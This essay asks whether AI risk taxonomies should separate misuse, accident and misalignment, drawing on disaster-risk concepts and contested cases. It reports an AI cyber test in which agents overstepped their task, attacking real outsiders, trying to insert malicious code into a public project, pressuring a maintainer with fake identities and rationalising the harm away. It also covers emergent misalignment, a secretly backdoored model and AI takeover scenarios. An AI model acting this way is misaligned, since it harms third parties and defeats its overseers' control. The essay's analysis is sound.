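# Should AI risk taxonomies separate misuse, accident and misalignment?

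## Two ways to describe a risk: by its cause and by what it can harm

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms that artificial intelligence might cause. The research group MIT FutureTech has counted at least 74 such taxonomies, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). One familiar kind sorts risks by what went wrong. In misuse, someone uses the system to do harm. In an accident, something fails without anyone intending it. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Versions of this division appear in company research plans, textbooks and intergovernmental reports.

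Researchers who study earthquakes, floods and epidemics ask not only what might strike, but also who lives in its path, how well the buildings would hold up, and whether rescuers could reach the people inside. In their view, a hazard becomes a disaster only if the society it strikes is vulnerable to it. If the same is true of AI, a list of ways AI can go wrong leaves out much of what determines the harm.

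An analyst can describe the same event both by its cause and by what it harms. Suppose a criminal forges a voice message with AI and empties a pensioner's bank account. Calling this misuse draws attention to the criminal, and perhaps to the company whose model forged the voice, while asking why the pensioner was so easy to rob draws attention to a bank that pays out on the basis of a phone call. An agency with one budget has to divide its attention among them, and the headings on its list of risks will partly determine how it does so.

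### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is harm that the people using an AI system wanted or knowingly accepted, as with the forged voice message. An accident is harm that an AI system causes but nobody involved wanted. For example, a system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend.

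Misuse and accident are kinds of harm, distinguished by whether anyone wanted the harm, whereas misalignment is a condition of the system that could in principle last for years without hurting anybody. When a misaligned system causes harm that no human wanted, the event also looks like an accident. Much of the disagreement between sources comes from how they classify this overlap.

Early texts treated misalignment as a kind of accident. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained in May 2016 why Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, meant to make AI a priority. The post divides most risks into "misuse risks" and "accident risks", and groups the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs, separately. Under accident, Karnofsky listed mismatches between the goals programmers intend and the goals they formally specify, and failures to detect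 that circumstances have changed. Harm from a highly intelligent system working towards the wrong goal therefore counted as an accident.

A month later Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave that heading its technical content. They defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system, and sorted them by where in the design process the error enters. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it is rewarded for an office free of visible mess, it might cover the mess up or disable its own vision. Or the designer may be able to tell good behaviour from bad but cannot check often, so the robot has to work out from limited feedback which stray objects are rubbish and which belong to somebody. Or the objective may be right but the learning goes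 wrong, and the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet or applies habits from the office on a factory floor. Many readers today would classify the wrong-objective cases as misalignment, but in 2016 they were leading examples of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of these problems with real cases to look for what the technical framework had left out.

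Misalignment soon became a separate category. Dewey (2017), who then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, divided the field into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which arise from how influential actors respond to advanced AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, still called the older split between misuse and accident a prevailing approach. They objected that it neglects structural causes, meaning features of the environment, such as competition, that raise risk regardless of who the individual actors are.

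Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, separated all three categories by asking whose wishes the outcome fulfils. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, and it happened through error. This distinction works only if an AI system counts as a party with wishes. To anyone who takes "the AI wanted it" as loose shorthand for the behaviour that training produced, misalignment is a kind of accident, as Amodei and colleagues classified it. Grace also found the categories less helpful when applied to specific scenarios, and described a business owner, Bob, whose purchase of an AI system fits all three.

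Current usage has not settled the matter. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They use four headings:

- **Misuse:** the user intentionally instructs the system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent.
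- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. The burnt-out power line is their example.
- **Structural risks:** harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, which a change to one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented.

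Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from the neighbouring category by what the system knew, whereas Grace did so by what it wanted. They use "knowing" very broadly, to cover an instinctive bias and even a model that training has taught to believe that a harmful action is good. Their definitions also depend throughout on what the developer intended. Oddly, this means that if a company built a system to do harm and then used it that way, the definitions, read literally, would count this as neither misuse nor misalignment. Shah and colleagues grouped the risks by which countermeasures work against them, and they state that the result is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps.

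The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, groups risks into "Risks from malicious use", "Risks from malfunctions" and "Systemic risks". Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and flawed code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Accident and misalignment therefore share a heading again, much as they did in 2016. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment, such as disruption of labour markets. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The report warns that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, its section on manipulation is under malicious use but also covers people's dependence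 on AI, which it describes as an unintentional harm.

Textbook writers and academics vary the scheme further. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter from a French AI safety centre, has misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, with no heading for accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents separately from both misuse and misalignment, and compares them to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft over a missing hyphen. Different texts can also put the same harm in different categories. CeSIA treats problems that arise when several AI systems interact as misalignment, while Shah and colleagues would call most such failures structural. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects rival groupings. One consists of malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another sorts risks by accountability, with headings such as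 "willful indifference" and "criminal weaponization".

Some taxonomies do not sort risks by cause, or do so inconsistently. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a widely used DeepMind taxonomy whose six groups are based mostly on the kind of harm, including misinformation and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has five "areas" of impact, but they are not all defined in the same way. "Misuse and Criminal Risks" is named for a cause, "Critical System Risks" for the thing in danger, and "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" for the size of the harm. Even a consistent list of harms would give disaster planners only part of what they ask for. It would identify hospitals as possible victims but would not explain why one hospital stops working and another keeps running.

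### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and resilience

An expert working group drew up the official version of the disaster vocabulary for the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted the group's report in February 2017. A single earthquake under an imaginary hillside town can show what each term adds.

A hazard is an event or process that could cause harm, in this case the shaking of the ground. The UN's disaster reduction office, then called UNISDR, classed earthquakes with floods, storms and droughts as "physical" hazards (UNISDR, 2015). It avoided the word "natural" because urbanisation, environmental damage and climate change also shape hazards. Exposure means the people, systems and assets that a hazard can reach, here the townspeople, the school and the water main. If the same earthquake struck an uninhabited valley, no people would be exposed to it.

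Vulnerability is the set of conditions that make those exposed likely to be harmed when the hazard reaches them. It can differ greatly between two equally exposed families on the same street. UNDRR's *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017) traces the conditions to "physical, social, economic and environmental factors or processes", which cover more than bad masonry. The town may also have a building code that no inspector enforces, and tenants who know their block is unsafe but cannot afford to leave.

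Capacity is the resources and skills people use to anticipate, withstand and recover from a hazard. It includes equipment, institutions, leadership and social relationships. A trained rescue crew and a neighbour who remembers that an old man lives alone on the third floor both add to a town's capacity. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock, recover and adapt. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* adds that recovery should be "timely and efficient". A town can have capacity and still lack resilience. For example, it might have a well-stocked hospital but recover slowly because a bridge on the only road to the hospital fell.

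The UN definition of disaster risk ties most of these terms together. Risk is the potential loss of life, injury or damage over a given period, and it depends on four inputs:

risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity)

The definition doesn't specify the function *f*, so it doesn't justify multiplying four scores and trusting the product. It does establish that the hazard is one input among several. Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but the town can reinforce its school, keep new houses off the steepest slope and train a second rescue crew. Mitigation means any measure taken beforehand to lower a risk, whether it acts on hazard, exposure or vulnerability. With AI, unlike with earthquakes, people build the source of the hazard and could build it differently, which is one reason to be careful about applying the same terms to it.

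### What a taxonomy is for

The value of a risk taxonomy depends on what it is used for. The simplest use is finding risks. A list of categories prompts people to think of dangers they would otherwise miss and to notice patterns in past incidents. The AIAAIC repository, a public collection of more than 2,200 AI incidents covered by the media, labels its entries with a taxonomy, which researchers have extended to 9 categories of harm with 69 subcategories. Overlap between categories matters little for this purpose, but a missing category can lead people to overlook a whole class of harm.

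The choice of category matters more when it assigns responsibility. CeSIA describes its categories as a division by who is responsible for the risk, and if that is their purpose, moving an event to a different category shifts the blame. Krueger (2023) objected for this reason in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world.

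A taxonomy can also help people choose safety measures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that thinking about misuse directs attention to a malicious individual's motives and access, while thinking about accidents directs it to an engineer's competence and caution. A remedy for one problem can sometimes worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably serves its user's goals will also serve the goals of a murderous user. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, but a planner who kept both dangers under one heading could easily miss it. This is among the best practical reasons in the literature for using separate headings.

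People also make decisions about money and effort one category at a time. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was tentatively less likely to focus on his residual category, the effects of widespread use, because he expected those harms to develop gradually, to be less extreme and to be somewhat less neglected by others. Open Philanthropy's page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* matched grants for technical research to accidents, and grants for strategic and policy work to improving society's preparedness. Shah and colleagues likewise left mistakes and structural risks out of the scope of their paper. Each choice came with reasons, so these examples don't prove that the categories distorted anyone's judgement.

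A planner who started from capacity would collect different facts. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from advanced AI, including their institutions, technical evaluation and emergency response. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. A country could use that finding without first deciding whether its next incident will be misuse, accident or misalignment.

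### Keep the division, add to it, or replace it

One argument for separating misuse, accident and misalignment in AI risk taxonomies is that people otherwise miss the difference between deliberate and unintended harm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Krueger's post, reported that newcomers readily picture someone using AI to kill on purpose, but have trouble believing that anyone is worried about a system whose operators never wanted the harm. Byrnes wanted a pair of terms to distinguish the two cases, whichever terms were chosen.

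Another answer is to keep the division by cause and add vulnerability to it, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to "complement" the categories of misuse and accident with a structural perspective. Bengio and colleagues already do something like this. Their chapter on risks is organized by cause, and their chapter on risk management has a section on societal resilience, which includes strengthening critical infrastructure so that it can absorb shocks that other safeguards fail to prevent.

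The most radical answer is to replace the division between misuse, accident and misalignment. Krueger asked people to stop presenting accident and misuse as a dichotomy, at least without caveats, and to spell out what they mean. A disaster planner might go further and start with hospitals, payment systems and elections, ask what makes each of them fragile, and treat the cause of any damage as a detail to fill in later.

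The choice between these answers depends largely on how often a risk's cause changes what people should do about it. A hospital that loses its patient records needs working backups, whether a criminal, a software fault or a misaligned system caused the loss. If most cases are like that, separating misuse, accident and misalignment adds little to the hospital's plan. But a criminal who learns about the backups may attack them next, unlike a software fault. Some hazards could also be large enough to overwhelm any hospital, however well prepared.

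## Intention and blame: cases that fit more than one category

People have to identify the cause of a risk before they can ask whether it changes what they should do, and for misuse, accident and misalignment, the cause depends on what people intended. In the burnt-out power line example, the failure is an accident if the operators forgot to tell the AI system that the line needed maintenance, but misuse if one of them deliberately withheld that information, hoping the line would fail. The wire, the software and the commands are the same in both cases. Misalignment also depends on intention, because a system is misaligned only relative to aims that somebody intended. An engineer who examined a system but knew nothing about the people around it could not tell whether it was misaligned or doing what its makers had wanted.

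The word "intention" also conflates several states of mind. If a paint manufacturer empties waste into a river to kill the fish because she hates the anglers downstream, she intends the harm. If she only wants to save the cost of disposal but knows the fish will die, she foresees the harm without intending it. If she never asked where the drain led, though any careful owner would have, she is negligent because she should have foreseen the harm but didn't.

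It is hard to classify the case of the manufacturer who knew that fish would die but did not want them to. It isn't misuse under Grace's definition, which requires that the people involved wanted the bad outcome. A broader definition that also counts harm people knowingly accepted would cover it. But the harm still looks like an accident too, because nobody wanted the fish to die.

### A business owner who suspects what is coming

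Grace's example of Bob resembles that of the paint manufacturer, except that the harm comes centuries later. In the example, companies can buy AI systems that plan business strategy, and many do because the systems are profitable. In the long run the systems accumulate resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, which leaves a worthless future. Bob has to decide whether to buy a system that will make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one. He suspects that if companies keep buying these systems, AI will be running the whole world in a few centuries. Grace expects him to buy one without hesitating, just as businesses run petrol vehicles even when their staff believe that climate change will be a catastrophe in the distant future.

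Bob wanted a good business. He did not want AI systems to take over, though he suspected they would. The technology's makers and the legislators may never have meant to leave such a decision to Bob, so for them the takeover could count as an accident. It fulfils the AI systems' strange values, which suggests misalignment. Since people like Bob chose the outcome knowingly, Grace thinks it also "sounds like misuse". The outcome needed both Bob's willingness and the systems' misalignment, so Grace sees little sense in tracing it to one party's values.

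Which labels fit depends on the definitions used. Read strictly, Grace's own definition of misuse excludes Bob because he did not want the bad outcome. Google DeepMind's definition also excludes him because he never instructed the system to do anything harmful. Shah and colleagues would more likely call the case structural, because one customer's refusal to buy would change nothing.

Only the broader definition of misuse might include Bob, and it is unclear whether his suspicion amounts to knowing acceptance. If he thought a takeover was 90% likely, most people would say he accepted it, but if he thought the chance was one in a million, he took the kind of gamble that everyone takes by driving to work. The word "misuse" doesn't specify how likely a takeover must seem to a customer before he counts as a misuser.

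### A would-be dictator whose AI escapes

Replying to Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger raised the case of someone who tries to become dictator with the help of AI but doesn't know how to make the AI do what he wants. The AI escapes his control and causes a different harm from the enormous one he intended. Bensinger classed this as an accident, because "it doesn't actually matter what you wanted to do with the AI" if you are completely unable to achieve it. The events and the outcome will look much like those of any other accident.

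That argument is convincing about the machine, because preventing the escape takes the same technical work whether the owner is a tyrant or a charity. It is less convincing about the events before the escape. The would-be dictator had to get computing power, recruit or deceive staff and keep his plan secret. The police could have stopped him at any of those points with the methods they use against other conspirators, but those methods would be useless against a well-meaning company that made the same technical mistake. Bensinger's rule ignores an intention that helped cause the disaster, since the man would not have built the system if he had not wanted to be a dictator.

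The rule also works less well if the AI obeys for a while. Suppose it helps the dictator seize the capital and imprison his opponents, then escapes two years later. The imprisonments are misuse and the escape is misalignment. An incident list could record them as two entries, but a single entry with one label would leave one of them out.

### A model that secretly serves one person

Now suppose that control never fails. An engineer at an AI company secretly trains its model to favour the engineer's interests, whoever is using it. Millions of people use the model for ordinary work, and when a question touches the engineer's investments or rivals, the model slants its advice. The engineer wanted and foresaw this, but colleagues and customers know nothing about it.

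From the engineer's point of view the model is aligned and the harm is misuse, but from everyone else's the model is misaligned, because it pursues aims they did not intend. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. The definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. That usually doesn't matter, because makers and users want roughly the same thing, but in this case it determines whether the model counts as misaligned.

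Shah and colleagues do specify whose intent counts, the developer's, but "developer" is ambiguous here. The model is misaligned if the word means the company, but it does just what its developer intended if the word means whoever did the training. Evan Murphy, who also replied to Krueger, suggested keeping "misuse" for cases in which an AI is aligned with its operators and the operators want to do unsavoury things with it. That definition would fit a dictator with an obedient AI, but it fits the engineer's case badly because the company operates the model and is one of the victims.

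Each label leads to a useful check. If the company treats the problem as misalignment, it will test the model for hidden aims, and a good test would find them however they got there. If it treats the problem as misuse by an insider, it will check who can alter the training data and whether one person can do so alone. If it had never checked this before, it might also be negligent, even though it didn't want the model to have hidden aims. The company would be foolish to skip either check because the other matched the official label.

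### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues demonstrated "emergent misalignment" in 2025. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on one narrow kind of example, in which an assistant answered with computer code that contained security vulnerabilities. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

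Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the broad misbehaviour, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause it. The code's apparent purpose also seems to matter, perhaps because bad code is harmless as a teaching example but not when an assistant secretly gives it to a customer.

The researchers chose the insecure code deliberately, to see what it would do, so their experiment is neither misuse nor an accident. Outside the laboratory the same training could fall under several headings. Imagine three companies that fine-tune the same model on the same data:

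- A criminal company wants a coding assistant that plants weaknesses in its customers' software. It ordered the insecure code but not the toxic conversation, so one training run has produced both misuse and something that nobody asked for.
- A careless company buys the data cheaply and never looks at it. It wanted neither result, and it should have checked.
- A careful company did its training in 2024. It reviewed the data, missed some of the vulnerabilities, and had no published result to warn it that they might affect anything except code.

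All three companies end up with the same model. An engineer would repair it the same way in each case, but a judge would treat the companies very differently. A developer who made the same mistake today would not have the careful company's excuse, because Betley and colleagues have since shown that bad examples in one area can spoil behaviour in others. A taxonomy of AI systems should not reclassify a model because somebody published a paper, but a taxonomy of conduct should put the later case under a different heading, since people's duties grow with what they can be expected to know.

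The model's behaviour may not count as "misalignment", despite the name of the effect, because the definition refers to aims and a model that answers a harmless question with something vicious may not be pursuing one. Amodei and colleagues, writing in 2016, would have called the behaviour an accident whether or not the model had an aim.

### The July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well AI agents could break into computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public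 software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody at the institute wanted an attack on outsiders, but several of its choices made one possible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and, to measure the models' full capabilities, had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms both points. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs, the agent had the instructions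 it needed and broke the rules anyway, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened. Nobody told the agent to deceive people, but AISI did not specifically forbid it either, because it had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

It is harder to say what the model foresaw. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for AISI, examines this question. During a long task, Mythos 5 worked from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it direct questions. When questioned with about four clarifications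 added, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

These results are hard to classify under the definitions of Shah and colleagues, who separate misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knew it was causing harm. When asked, Mythos 5 appeared to know. But while it was working, it often reasoned on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated, or did not consider harm at all. For example, it took a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which supported the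 conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They also caution that their evidence is largely the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify.

Anthropic ran its own replays, and the results are probably compatible with AISI's despite an apparent conflict. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. In replays that started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, or 5% after edits showing that it was dealing with real developers. AISI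 added its clarifications at a similarly late stage, when the model was already about to submit the code. A reminder about real people seems to help while the model is still choosing a plan and to do very little afterwards. If so, the question "did the system know?" can have different answers at different points in the same run.

Both investigations treat the incident as an alignment failure. It was one on AISI's definition, because the model went beyond the limits of its task. It is less clearly one on Grace's definition, because AISI says the agent was trying to complete the challenge, so its final aim was the one people had given it and it chose only the means. The case for calling it an accident is about as strong, because nobody wanted the attack and people had left several security gaps. Strictly speaking, it was a near miss, because no harm came to light. Misuse is the only category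 that clearly does not fit, although AISI runs such tests partly to learn whether people could misuse the models for cyberattacks.

Classifying by human intention would also separate this incident from some very similar ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts it with three incidents the company disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In those, the models could reach the internet only because somebody had misconfigured a test environment, whereas AISI had granted access on purpose. That difference is important for studying how evaluators make decisions, but it does little to explain why the models attacked strangers once they could reach them.

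Anthropic's disclosure came two days after AISI had stopped its own runs, too late to serve as a warning. Evaluators now have ample warning. When Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its attempts that the results it was getting were fabricated. Even so, an evaluator who repeated the July arrangements today could hardly claim to be surprised.

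### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

Krueger's objection to the pair "accident" and "misuse" starts from the expectation that companies will deploy AI recklessly or negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to others. Krueger considers this the default for any technology that can significantly harm outsiders, unless governments regulate it. The replies mostly argued about the terms instead of this premise.

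The next premise is that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unpredictable. Krueger thinks that some developers almost certainly do see the danger, and that good intentions don't excuse the rest. To John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, the word instead suggests a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thinks "structural" is the word that lets people off, because it sounds as though no particular person or organisation did anything wrong.

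Steven Byrnes added that in ordinary speech, calling something an accident doesn't excuse it. Someone who drives with their eyes closed for a dare can "accidentally" crash into a shop and still be blamed, and President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that road safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Krueger called Shah's argument a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives for developers to be less cautious.

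Both sides can produce real examples, so some listeners evidently take "accident" to imply blame and others take it to excuse people from blame. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which reaction is more common. Perhaps most usefully, Seb Farquhar observed that Krueger and Wentworth need not disagree. Much of the danger may come from events that people cause through negligence rather than intent. Wentworth would call these accidents and Krueger would not, but neither denies that they happen.

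Krueger replied that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, as the villain suggested by the word "misuse" does. Many people, however, are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit, which is roughly Bob's position. Bensinger answered that the distinction between misuse and accident looks better if one considers more than human extinction, since somebody might well want a worldwide dictatorship and use AI to get one. He found it entirely natural to contrast very bad outcomes that the developers intended with those they did not. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. His own view, given elsewhere in the discussion, was that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

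Krueger later explained that the main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, as though every catastrophe had to be one or the other. Byrnes came to agree, and gave the example of two warring countries that each use very capable AI to try to win, in a war that kills everyone. The systems did what the generals asked, so this is not an accident in Byrnes's sense, but Byrnes did not want to call it misuse either. Krueger doubted that even this outcome counts as intended, since the designers had not meant to wipe out humanity, and suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. For example, a general who orders an AI to win the war has not said what it should do if winning would kill everyone.

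Bensinger objected to the word "accident" because it sounds minor, as when someone breaks a plate, but the word was hard to replace. Murphy proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger predicted that a machine learning researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" would think "I don't feel reckless at my day job" and stop worrying. The term would also draw attention to the developer's psychology and away from the properties of the AI.

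Krueger wants people to avoid the word "accident" for the risk from unaligned AI, but the post *Proposal* recommends using it and comparing the risk to accidents with heavy machinery. It argues that society handles industrial accidents better than it handles AI. A factory owner cannot satisfy a safety inspector with good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan. The word could therefore be useful to people who want AI developers to face the same scrutiny as factory owners. One commenter objected that an overwhelmingly powerful system that chooses to destroy humanity is more like an enemy in a war than a faulty machine. Another noted that "accident" implies a deviation from a safe normal course, whereas with AI the bad outcome may be the normal course.

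### A ladder instead of a pair

Criminal lawyers have long needed more than two categories of culpability, and Krueger's post includes a slide on them, adapted from Henry Ashton. Legal systems differ in the details, but the main levels are intention, recklessness and negligence. Reckless people knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. Negligent people fail to notice such a risk when a reasonable person in their place would have noticed it. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal legislation, splits intention into purpose, where someone wants the result, and knowledge, where someone is practically certain it will happen.

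Suppose that a company uses an AI agent to tidy up a hospital's records, and the agent deletes them.

| Level of fault | The company's state of mind | Label if misuse means only wanted harm | Label if misuse includes knowingly accepted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted the records gone, to hide evidence | Misuse | Misuse |
| Knowledge | It wanted a cheaper database and was practically certain that the agent would delete records | Accident | Misuse |
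| Recklessness | It had seen the agent delete records in trials and went ahead anyway | Accident | Unclear |
| Negligence | It ran no trials, though a careful company would have | Accident | Accident |
| No fault | It ran careful trials and had no reason to expect the deletion | Accident | Accident |

If misuse covers only wanted harm, four of the five companies have had an accident, including one that was practically certain harm would result. The broader definition classifies that company's case as misuse. It leaves the reckless company's classification in doubt, because accepting a risk of harm is not quite the same as accepting the harm. Both definitions put the company that ran no trials in the same category as the company that did everything right. Krueger's complaint is largely about this grouping, so choosing between the definitions cannot resolve it.

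One person can have different levels of blame for different outcomes. A would-be dictator who plans to seize power does so on purpose, but may be merely reckless about the chance that his AI will escape. Levels of blame may also differ between people involved in the same event, as with the company, the managers and the safety driver behind the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Labelling the whole event "accident" or "misuse" doesn't record these differences.

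The legal test for negligence also partly answers Bensinger's worry about researchers who do not feel reckless. A court compares what a person did with what a reasonable person would have done, whether or not the person felt careless. This comparison is still uncertain for AI because there is little settled practice to measure anyone against. UK AISI notes that open internet access and disabled filters were common in tests of advanced models. Following common practice counts in its favour, though a whole profession can be careless.

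But the ladder ranks people by blame, which is little help to an engineer deciding what to repair. The hospital's records might be missing because the agent misread an instruction, or because it had learned in training that a smaller database earns a higher score. These faults need different repairs, yet either could occur on any of the lower four rungs. A misalignment category can record which kind of fault the system had, which a finding of negligence cannot.

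### How much a vague border matters

A vague border is a weak objection to a category if most cases fall clearly inside or outside it. Where an official has to decide the doubtful cases, a rule can settle them. For example, a regulator could declare that a company knowingly accepts a harm if the company's own tests indicate a chance above 5%. The figure would be arbitrary, as speed limits are, but companies could plan around it.

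A rule of that kind would help with Bob's case, but not with the engineer's secretly loyal model, which is aligned with one person and misaligned with millions, or with the dictator, who had both a murderous plan and a technical failure. In these two cases the facts are clear and two labels apply. More exact definitions cannot remove the overlap, because it comes from the number of people involved rather than from vagueness. The cases therefore count against requiring a single label per event, but much less against the categories themselves, which an analyst can keep by recording intention as one property among several.

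How serious this is depends on how common such cases are, and the participants disagree about that. Grace insists that Bob is not unusual and that an economy could quite naturally destroy the future in this way. Byrnes, replying to Krueger, regards cases in which the designers' intentions are unclear as mostly edge cases, because an AI that seeks power and kills everyone is plainly doing something its designers never wanted. Bob, the dictator, the engineer, emergent misalignment and the AISI test can't show how common such cases are, because they were chosen for being hard to classify, and only the AISI test was an incident in the outside world. A criminal who forges a voice message with AI to rob a pensioner has committed misuse by any definition, and much other AI fraud will be just as easy to classify.

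How much harm a wrong label does also depends on its use. If a team is listing possible dangers, a case that fits two headings will probably be listed twice, which does no damage. If an insurer or a court relies on the label, "accident" could cover anything from bad luck to a known and serious risk, so the ladder of blame is much safer. If the purpose is to choose safety measures, people can often act on two labels at once. After the July test, UK AISI began tightening its control of internet access, monitoring tests as they run and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Those measures would make sense if the incident was an accident. The institute also investigated the model's alignment, and it did not first need to decide whether the incident was an accident or misalignment.

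## Structural causes: competition, incentives and organisations

Misuse, accident and every rung of the ladder of blame describe a person or a system close to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that people who think in terms of misuse and accident tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in a way nobody intended. They then choose remedies that target that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. Often the chain is much longer, and somebody could have intervened earlier.

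Their example of a technology that did harm without malfunctioning or being used maliciously is the European railway network of 1914. Its timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a world war. The railways worked as intended, though historians still debate how much they contributed to the war.

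### Would it help if one actor behaved differently?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from individual conduct by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person or organisation had behaved better. If a terrorist loses access to a drone, or an engineer checks the code more patiently, it may well be. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

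The result of the test depends on who counts as one actor. Suppose ten companies are racing to release similar products, and each cuts its safety testing because it expects the others to. An engineer who asks for more tests will probably be overruled, and a company that slows down on its own may lose its customers to the other nine. But a regulator with power over all ten could greatly reduce the risk with one decision. The test is therefore useful for finding out who has enough power to change a risk, but it is weak evidence that nobody is responsible for it.

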